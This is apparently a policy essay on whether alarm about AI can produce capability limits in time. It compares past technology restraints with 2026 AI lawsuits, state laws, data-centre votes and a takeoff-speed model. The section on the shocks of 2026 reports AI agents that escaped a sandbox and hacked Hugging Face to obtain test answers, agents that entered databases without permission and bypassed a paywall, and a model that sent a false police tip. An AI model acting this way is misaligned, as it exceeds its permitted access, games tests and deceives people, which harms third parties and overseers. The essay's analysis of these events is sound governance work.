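All these rules followed a visible shock or, in the case of recombinant DNA, a technique that already worked. A newer debate concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Most of the molecules of life could in principle exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known organisms use almost entirely the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite set. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets partly by shape, so a hardy mirror bacterium might be able to infect people, animals and plants while having few natural enemies.

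In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against ever creating mirror life. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had considered it a long-term goal until their own analysis, set out in a 299-page technical report, changed their minds. They thought the capability was at least ten years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), from the think tank RAND, estimates ten to 30 years.

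Alarm about mirror life has spread quickly among institutions. Scientists at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks (*Danger in the mirror*, The Biologist). A UNESCO committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to make mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the parts (BBC Science Focus). A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the prohibited kinds of research (Wain-Hobson, 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*).

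That footnote came 19 months after the warning, which is fast. But the government wrote the policy in response to a different alarm, about viruses made more dangerous in laboratories, and added mirror life because a suitable rule was already in preparation. The response elsewhere has been much weaker. Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. There is no binding worldwide ban, and many existing restrictions don't cover privately funded research.

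Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers restraint on mirror bacteria promising because, unlike nuclear weapons, they seem to offer hardly any benefits, and leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe agree that nobody should make them. But mirror-image molecules, the parts from which such bacteria would be built, last longer in the body and can make good drugs. Stopping all work on these molecules would mean giving up potential treatments, and scientists disagree about how close to a living organism research should be allowed to get. Some also question the danger. One scientist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) thought the warning had neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the range of drugs available.

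RAND has also proposed an American strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. RAND argues that waiting for evidence would be useless, because there may be few warning signs and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. People who expect alarm about AI to come too late make nearly the same argument. The mirror-life case is encouraging in one way, since it shows that experts can get a rule adopted before anyone has been hurt. But no company has yet built a business on mirror bacteria, and scientists who drop the idea are giving up something they may not be able to make until the 2040s.

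### How long the rules took

Each delay depends on the event it is measured from, so the table lists that event. It counts rules that had practical force, including conditions on funding, even without legislation.

| Technology | What started the clock | First rule with practical force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Orders to shut similar reactors, by May 1979 | Under 2 months |
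| Gain-of-function research | Laboratory accidents, June 2014 | Funding pause, October 2014 | 4 months |
| Mirror life | Scientists' warning, December 2024 | US funding ban, July 2026 | 19 months |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg's letter, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
| Modified crops in Europe | Soya shipments, late 1996 | Stop on approvals, June 1999 | About 2½ years |
| CFCs | Ozone hole report, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol in force, January 1989 | 3 years 7 months |
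| Biological weapons | Sheep deaths in Utah, March 1968 | Convention in force, March 1975 | 7 years |
| Nuclear tests | Pacific fallout, March 1954 | Treaty in force, October 1963 | 9 years 7 months |
| Fossil fuels | Hansen's testimony, June 1988 | Kyoto Protocol in force, February 2005 | 16 years 8 months |
| Atomic weapons | Hiroshima, August 1945 | None under the Baruch Plan | Never |

A rapid takeoff would last about two years at most. The only rules in the table that arrived within that time came from an American agency or the White House, using control it already had over licences or research money, and none of them bound another country. Every treaty took longer. The quickest, the ozone treaty, had the advantage of a framework convention that governments had signed two months before scientists reported the hole.

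American officials have no comparable power over AI. The leading companies do not need federal research grants and, unlike reactor operators, do not need a licence. If Congress created such a power in advance, a warning shot could lead to a binding order in weeks, as Three Mile Island did. Without one, the slower precedents fit best.

### What the successful limits had in common

Four conditions recur in these cases. A substitute makes a limit easier to obey, as when refrigerator makers switched to other gases. If there are few producers, a government can find them all and bring them together. When violations are visible, each party can keep to the limit without trusting the others. If the technology has little military value, a country that obeys need not fear defeat by one that cheats. The entries below are rough judgements made in hindsight.

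| Technology | Substitute? | Few producers? | Visible violations? | Low military value? | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, almost everywhere |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Yes, underground | Yes | Yes | No, but testing could continue | Yes, among signatories |
| New nuclear power stations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some countries |
| Modified crops | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, in Europe |
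| Recombinant DNA | Partly | Yes, at first | Partly | It seemed so | Yes, until NIH relaxed it |
| Gain-of-function research | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | For federal money, for three years |
| Biological weapons | For nuclear powers | Yes | No | Governments disagreed | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Atomic weapons in 1946 | No | Yes | No | No | No limit adopted |
| Fossil fuels | Not in 1988 | No | Mostly | No | No |

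Having few producers clearly isn't enough, since only one country made nuclear weapons in 1946 and international control still failed. Visibility isn't enough either. Coal-fired power stations are easy to see and are still widely used. The limits that lasted best were those where a substitute existed and violations were visible. The test ban suggests that a good enough substitute can make up for high military value, because underground testing still gave the military nearly everything it wanted.

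A technology may not need to have low military value for states to give it up. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists dozens of abandoned or delayed technologies in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, which were meant to spread "death dust". Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima never went beyond the design stage. But here too, states often gave up weapons because they had a substitute, either the protection of an ally's weapons or something better.

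AI Impacts has closely studied three technologies that were held back and finds that social norms did much to restrain them. One is geoengineering, cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Yet most climate scientists oppose even research on it, and campaigners have stopped particular experiments. Such norms can be fragile. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold in two years.

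The other cases are nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics boards rarely allow them, partly because a board takes the blame if it approves a trial that goes wrong but gets little credit for one that goes well. An AI regulator might become cautious for the same reason, even if its officials had no strong views about superintelligence.

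AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness in its evidence is that the huge benefits of these technologies went mostly to the public. A vaccine maker could not have kept the value of all the lives saved, so it had less incentive to develop the vaccine than the total benefits suggest. An AI company, by contrast, expects to keep much of what its models earn.

### How AI compares

Existing models and specialised systems are partial substitutes for more advanced AI, and should make a halt easier for the public to bear. They would do much less for a company whose investors expect it to lead, or for a general who wants a better model than the enemy has. The test ban worked by leaving another route to the same end. For AI, the alternative to large training runs is better algorithms, and a limit on training runs that left this route open would not contain a software intelligence explosion.

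A handful of companies build frontier models, fewer than made CFCs, which makes them easier to regulate. But this advantage is shrinking. As the computation needed to match a given model falls, more organisations can match it, which did not happen with CFCs.

**Violations would be only partly visible.** A data centre is about as hard to hide as a power station, but it is difficult to tell from outside what it is being used for. AI Impacts points out that someone building a nuclear plant can be detected early, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. In this respect AI is closer to the Soviet laboratories, whose purpose stayed hidden even though the buildings were known.

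AI is a poor fit for the condition of low military value. The US and Chinese governments expect AI to matter in war, and AI that could automate research might improve every other weapon. The precedents are the Baruch Plan and the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

Maas adds conditions that have helped a single country or institution hold back from a technology without a treaty. The technology needed long and uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, one institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. AI is far from meeting the first condition, since companies sell each generation of models while building the next. A reader replying to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* contrasted AI with nuclear power, whose benefits take far longer to arrive. A developer can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few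 years later, so politicians who restrict it give up benefits they can already see. Several companies compete to build AI, so no single institution could cancel it as the Pentagon can cancel a missile. Public dislike is the condition most likely to have changed since Maas wrote in 2022.

Nuclear power stayed unattractive partly because utilities built few reactors, so engineers learned little about building them cheaply. AI may not follow this pattern, because a company can learn from using its models internally, and a ban on releases would interrupt only part of that learning.

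Finally, none of the successful limits stopped everyone. France and China kept testing nuclear weapons, and factories in China released banned CFCs for several years. The world could tolerate this because the harm was roughly proportional to the amount of testing or pollution, and a single factory could not destroy the ozone layer. AI Impacts notes that one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case a limit as successful as those on nuclear power would still not be enough. Incomplete limits would be much less worrying if AI risks instead grew in proportion to how widely companies deploy it.

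### How the choice of cases can mislead

How common restraint appears depends on which cases are counted. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and did not. These cases are useful for studying how restraint happens, but they cannot show how often it happens, because the project leaves out technologies that people feared and built anyway. Even the list of cases of restraint is mostly provisional, since AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes CFCs, modified crops and various weapons as plausible further cases that it has not investigated.

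Maas sees a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed better than the weapons that nobody built. Historians who notice such a case may assume that the technology would never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. In an online comment, Maas said he had gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed analysis.

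That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many technologies were candidates. Some of the cases also had causes other than public alarm. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as feared to be unsafe, and French hovertrains, which failed because of conflicts of interest among officials. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to taste, because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, though petrol cars could also go much further without stopping. These cases are weak evidence of what public alarm can achieve. He acknowledges that the reasons are often difficult to separate, and that restraint seemed to reflect real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases.

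The tables above have a selection problem, because their cases are famous, mostly American or European, and caused enough public argument for historians to write about them. A better test would take all the technologies that newspapers described as dangerous in a given year, such as 1975, and count how many of them governments restricted within two years. The four conditions are also open to doubt, because with only nine cases, some other four would probably fit as well. Two of them, visible violations and available substitutes, deserve more confidence than the table alone supports, because a limit is easier to maintain when people can see violations and have an alternative to what is restricted.

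The historical record also has a bias that more research could not remove. Maas compares the forgotten cases of restraint to the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people can only look back on a past they survived. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so the fact that no failure of restraint has yet killed everyone is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

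## What alarm about AI has produced so far

The response to AI itself is more direct evidence than the history of any older technology, though it covers less than four years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. President Biden's executive order did not last, and Congress passed no law on frontier models.

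California got further. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have been the first American law on frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then sponsored a more flexible bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, according to Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened even this bill, which lost provisions on safety and liability. SB 53 regulates conduct but does not impose the halt that the 2023 letter had asked for.

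### The shocks of 2026

In 2023 people mostly feared what AI might do later. That changed on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a sandbox, a supposedly isolated testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California later alleged in a legal complaint that about 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days (summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets.

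OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world (Newsweek, *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026). The description seems right, because nobody ordered the attack and it did little damage.

More incidents soon came to light. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which begins a lawsuit by four non-profits, lists several:

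- OpenAI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.
- An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission.
- An Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police.
- Anthropic's Claude got around a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote-count data.

The complaint also says that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. The plaintiffs want a court to stop these companies, so they have a reason to make the list as long as possible, but they cite published reports for each of the four incidents above.

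Nobody outside the companies knows how often they have lost control of their agents. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators this had happened more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed only 27 cases to the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the 80 cases are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If California is right, the public was not told about roughly two thirds of the events that might have alarmed it. The public also heard about some events late. The Australian intrusion happened in June, before the Hugging Face attack, but the press reports cited by the non-profits date from late September.

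The other main shock was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown after an Anthropic employee warned of a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". Wiblin says in an 80,000 Hours episode that he thinks the hack and Coxon's resignation did more than any other events to build support for action in Congress.

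Many experts had already given figures similar to the 10% estimate, and Amodei had said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP. Coxon's warning probably had more effect than those earlier statements because giving up a job is a sacrifice, and because people had just seen AI agents behave as worried researchers had described.

### What Americans say they want

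The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled American adults from 24 to 28 September. Eight in ten think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to the centre's release, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast" (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

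Very few people want to stop AI completely. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most worried that AI would harm people on its own, and an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China and that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes that Americans want AI to slow down. That view is much closer to Amodei's position than to the 2023 letter. People who hold it could still support a ban on superintelligence, because someone can want medical AI to continue and also oppose building a machine that nobody can control.

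How much voters care is less clear. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports a November NBC exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That figure combines two issues, and a voter can call several issues major, so it is compatible with Wiblin's estimate that AI came fourth or fifth among the drivers of the result. Either way, AI had become an issue that affected how people voted. But voters who wanted AI slowed had no obvious party to choose. In the September poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

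Many of these voters are worried about jobs. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry was a line of self-driving trucks on the interstate, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*. Legislators have also responded to this kind of fear. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a "No Robo Bosses Act", which California's legislature passed in 2026 to stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline workers. The act would give workers some protection, but it would not slow AI research.

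### What the companies and the White House did

OpenAI's response was the most dramatic. In September its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The company also cancelled the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and postponed its stock market listing.

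Pausing training limits AI capabilities, whereas cancelling a release limits only what customers can use. OpenAI's pause came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, faster than almost any of the historical rules on nuclear power, viruses or refrigerants. OpenAI also had to give something up, which makes the pause better evidence of alarm than a signature on a letter. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and no outsider could punish it for resuming too early. The same is true of Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model. Both companies kept releasing frontier models in the meantime, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) points out.

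In late September President Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to AP, the accord leaves open later regulation but relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The auditors could find useful information, but nothing in the accord limits AI capabilities.

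### Laws already on the books

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In September 2026 Newsom signed dozens more AI bills, some to protect children and workers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Two of them concern auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that check AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not prompt them. But it helps explain why Newsom then ordered state agencies to implement them faster, which fits the research on windows of opportunity.

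The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of very large models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That last power is strong over products, but it would do less about models that a company in California uses only internally.

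### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) gives a final count of 41 measures, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings on large industrial projects. Ohio alone had 21 measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports Ballotpedia's tally for the whole year, in which limits won 46 of the 47 contests decided by 4 November.

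These results came despite heavy spending by technology companies and their allies. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that they outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, but a much smaller ratio would still suggest that an unpopular industry can lose even when it outspends its opponents. More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives rather than from officials. The results are some of the best evidence for Barnett's view that people will act on their own fears without much help from professional campaigners.

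These fears, though, were mostly about living near a data centre. Voters complained about electricity prices, water use, noise and the loss of farmland, and many wanted a say in what companies built near them. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, argues that a town voting against a server campus is deciding about permits and costs, and that people who equate this with a vote to ban superintelligence misrepresent both. He is probably right about most voters, though some must have worried about superintelligence too.

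The measures' terms reflect these motives. Some towns approved outright bans, and one measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). But many measures are narrower. Some are short moratoria, lasting 180 days for example, and the most common type limits a site's electricity demand, usually to 25 megawatts.

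A 25-megawatt limit still allows large training runs. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, a site at the limit could run about 18,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, these chips would perform 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU's duties begin, in a little over five months. Newer chips would take less time.

State law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable, because they will face less new competition. Companies can also build in towns that want the tax revenue. If hundreds more towns and a few large states adopted limits, AI companies might run short of sites, which would slow the growth of training compute. These limits would not prevent a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new data centres.

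The winning candidates may matter more than the ballot measures. Sherrod Brown took an Ohio Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco with more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a pro-regulation group that gets substantial funding from Anthropic. He wants a federal regulator with real powers, but told an interviewer he was only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress. On the other side, according to Capital B, Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, the most any individual donor had ever contributed in one election cycle.

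### Asking judges to stop development

Like Congress and the president, a judge can impose a binding limit, and in 2026 several groups asked for one.

| Who sued | When | Defendants | Order they want on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | June, with a further request in September | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states | October | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values |
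| Four non-profits | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | No model more capable than each company's current best |
| California's attorney general | 16 November | OpenAI | An end to allegedly unlawful and dangerous practices |

The Florida case and the eight states' cases began with complaints that ChatGPT harms its users, for instance by coaching teenagers to hurt themselves. The requests to limit new models accompanied those complaints. Similarly, the American government added mirror life to a policy about dangerous viruses. A limit on self-improving AI could therefore come from a lawsuit about chatbots and children, a subject that frightens more parents than recursive self-improvement does.

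The non-profits have asked for the most. They argue that the companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe, cannot control them, and are therefore breaking California's law against unfair business practices. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that their complaint cites a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The complaint also relies on a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

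If a judge granted this request, the order would halt five of the most important American developers. The judge would first need a way to decide whether one model is more capable than another, the same problem that makes superintelligence hard to ban. The order would also hold each company at its current level and leave everyone else, including Chinese developers, free to overtake them. A court is a strange place to settle such questions, and most judges would probably prefer to leave them to a legislature.

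California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a more conventional case. He says that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a large number of people. Pusateri replied that Bonta was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count many more violations, and it could also make OpenAI give up profits. An order to change how the company tests its models would matter most for containment. No court has yet ruled on any of these requests.

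### California's plan for 2027

On 18 November, two days after the state sued OpenAI, Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond any rule now in force. The main ones, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would have the state set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and have independent evaluators test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

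The state could also order a developer to shut down a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. These conditions address some of the worries about emergency powers that outlast an emergency.

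A different recommendation matters more for a rapid takeoff. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. This cap would be a capability limit aimed at the feedback loop itself, and it could slow a software intelligence explosion. It would work only if the law defined AI research well enough that companies could not relabel it, and if the state had auditors who could tell the difference. An employee of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, so one option in the plan is for state officials to assign auditors to companies.

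None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and a law it passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. It could take effect the day the governor signs it, but only if two-thirds of each house votes for it. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Companies might sue, and Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules violate free speech, reach beyond California's borders, or let the state shut down a model without due process.

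Members of Congress have circulated several bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan, on subjects such as testing, incident reporting and kill switches. AP found no consensus on which ideas should go into a final law or whether that law should override state rules. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence is still in committee. Irreplaceable, one of the non-profits in the November lawsuit, has started a campaign worth at least $1 million for a halt to all frontier AI development. It models the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which drew enormous crowds to street protests but did not achieve a freeze.

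### Which rules bind, and what they limit

The table puts the main responses in order of date.

| Response | Date | Binding or voluntary | Kind of rule | In effect by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Binding | Conduct rule | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Binding | Conduct rule | From January 2027 |
| EU powers over very large models | August 2026 | Binding | Conduct rule, with power to recall a model | Yes |
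| California's two auditing laws | September 2026 | Binding on auditors | Conduct rule | Agencies are setting up the system |
| OpenAI's pause in training | September 2026 | Voluntary | Capability limit | Took effect, and OpenAI decides when it ends |
| OpenAI's cancelled release | September 2026 | Voluntary | Conduct rule, since it affects only what the company sells | Yes |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Conduct rule | Signed, without legal penalties |
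| Sanders and Casar bill | September 2026 | Would be binding | Capability limit | No |
| Local data-centre measures | November 2026 | Binding | Limit on buildings and electricity | Passed, with many existing projects protected |
| Lawsuits against developers | June to November 2026 | Binding if a court agrees | Some seek capability limits | No |
| California's recommendations | November 2026 | Would be binding | Conduct rules and a capability limit | No |
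| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | November 2026 | Voluntary | Capability limit | Yes |

Every binding rule on AI developers now in effect is a conduct rule. The only capability limits in effect are those that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves. Visible dangers have led to public alarm and then to new rules, at least in some places, but in almost four years they have not led to a law that limits how capable AI may become.

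Alarm may still produce a real limit on AI capabilities. The first major shock was less than five months ago, and most of the historical rules took longer than that. Several proposals in the table would set such a limit, whereas in the summer of 2025 hardly any legislator was discussing one. The voluntary limits also show that a company can stop quickly when it wants to. But OpenAI and Anthropic will have the most to lose from restraint when a rival is close behind and the next model looks most valuable, which is also when a limit would matter most.

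### How much one president explains

President Trump is the obvious explanation for the missing law. He has called concern about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax", according to Entrevue, and he sees the industry as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he has handled AI, but he can veto a bill without their approval, and Congress would find it very hard to override him. Legislators also may not spend months on a bill that they expect him to veto. Without Trump, Congress might well have passed a law in the autumn of 2026.

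It is much less clear that it would have passed a capability limit. Biden was president for almost two years after the 2023 letter, and his order asked companies for reports but set no ceiling on capability. The governor who vetoed SB 1047 was a Democrat. The European Union, where Trump has no veto, also chose conduct rules. A more general explanation is that conduct rules are easier to pass. Companies can accept them, legislators who disagree about the danger can still agree on testing, and nobody has to work out how to measure capability. Many voters also want AI to keep improving, only more slowly, and a legislator could reasonably think they are asking for audits and incident reports.

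California should soon provide better evidence. Trump cannot veto a state law, and Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules. Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both houses of the state legislature, and the speaker of the Assembly has called AI safety a top priority. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on the November recommendations. If the legislature passes the cap on AI doing AI research, Trump will look like the main reason there is no similar federal cap. If it passes the rest of the plan and drops the cap, something else must be the obstacle. When Becerra welcomed the recommendations, he named the safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and the shutdown power, but not the cap.

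## Whether there would be time to act

California's cap on AI doing AI research would by default take effect in January 2028 if it were passed in 2027. Some forecasters now expect that a leading company could do without its human researchers by then. Others note that these companies' agents still fail most half-day tasks. Whether a rule could take effect in time depends partly on who is right, and partly on how quickly a takeoff would go once it started.

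### How progress could feed on itself

The standard model of the feedback loop sets two forces against each other. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips. When S rises, the company's automated researchers do more work, which raises S further. But they also use up the easy ideas, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. In symbols:

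growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

The growth rate is a percentage per month, and c sets the starting speed. The return to research effort is a, and b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each time S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(a − b). If a is larger than b, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If the two are equal, S doubles at regular intervals. If b is larger, progress slows even though machines are doing all the research.

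Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.4, and the first doubling takes three months. The growth rate then rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, with each doubling, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 3.0, 2.6, 2.3, 2.0, 1.7 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 23 months.

| Doublings so far | Months elapsed | Software compared with the start | Length of the next doubling |
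|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 times | 3 months |
| 5 | 11.6 | 32 times | 6½ weeks |
| 10 | 17.4 | About 1,000 times | 23 days |
| 15 | 20.3 | About 33,000 times | 11 days |

The model must break down before month 23, because nothing real improves without limit. (A doubling of S also doesn't mean a doubling of intelligence, since S measures efficiency.) But the general shape matters for governments, because nearly all of the improvement comes in the second half of the time. At the end of the first half, around the fifth doubling, progress is only twice as fast as at the start.

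The total depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. If a is 0.7 instead of 0.6, the series ends after 16 months. If it is 0.5, the series ends after 45 months, almost a full presidential term, and if it is 0.4, there is no explosion.

### What a shortage of chips would change

The worked case assumes that extra researchers stay equally useful however many there are. In practice, they need chips for experiments, and if a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might be waiting to run theirs. In the model, this shortage lowers a as S rises, and the acceleration stops if a falls below b.

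A milder shortage would cap the speed of research at some multiple of its starting pace. If the cap is five times that pace, the worked case runs unchanged for 18.5 months, after which S doubles every 18 days. Even a cap of twice the starting pace makes no difference for most of the first year. A chip shortage could therefore limit how extreme a takeoff becomes without giving legislators much more time at the beginning, when they would need it.

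In a 2025 estimate for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. At recent rates, three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the models of early 2026. These figures were openly guesses, and they covered what would happen after companies automated AI research, not when they would do so.

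### What METR found inside Anthropic

Until November, outsiders knew little about how far along the loop already was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look any outsider has published. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal figures on training, computing power and unreleased models, read its forecasts for a future model, and interviewed employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, though they give it access and free use of their models.

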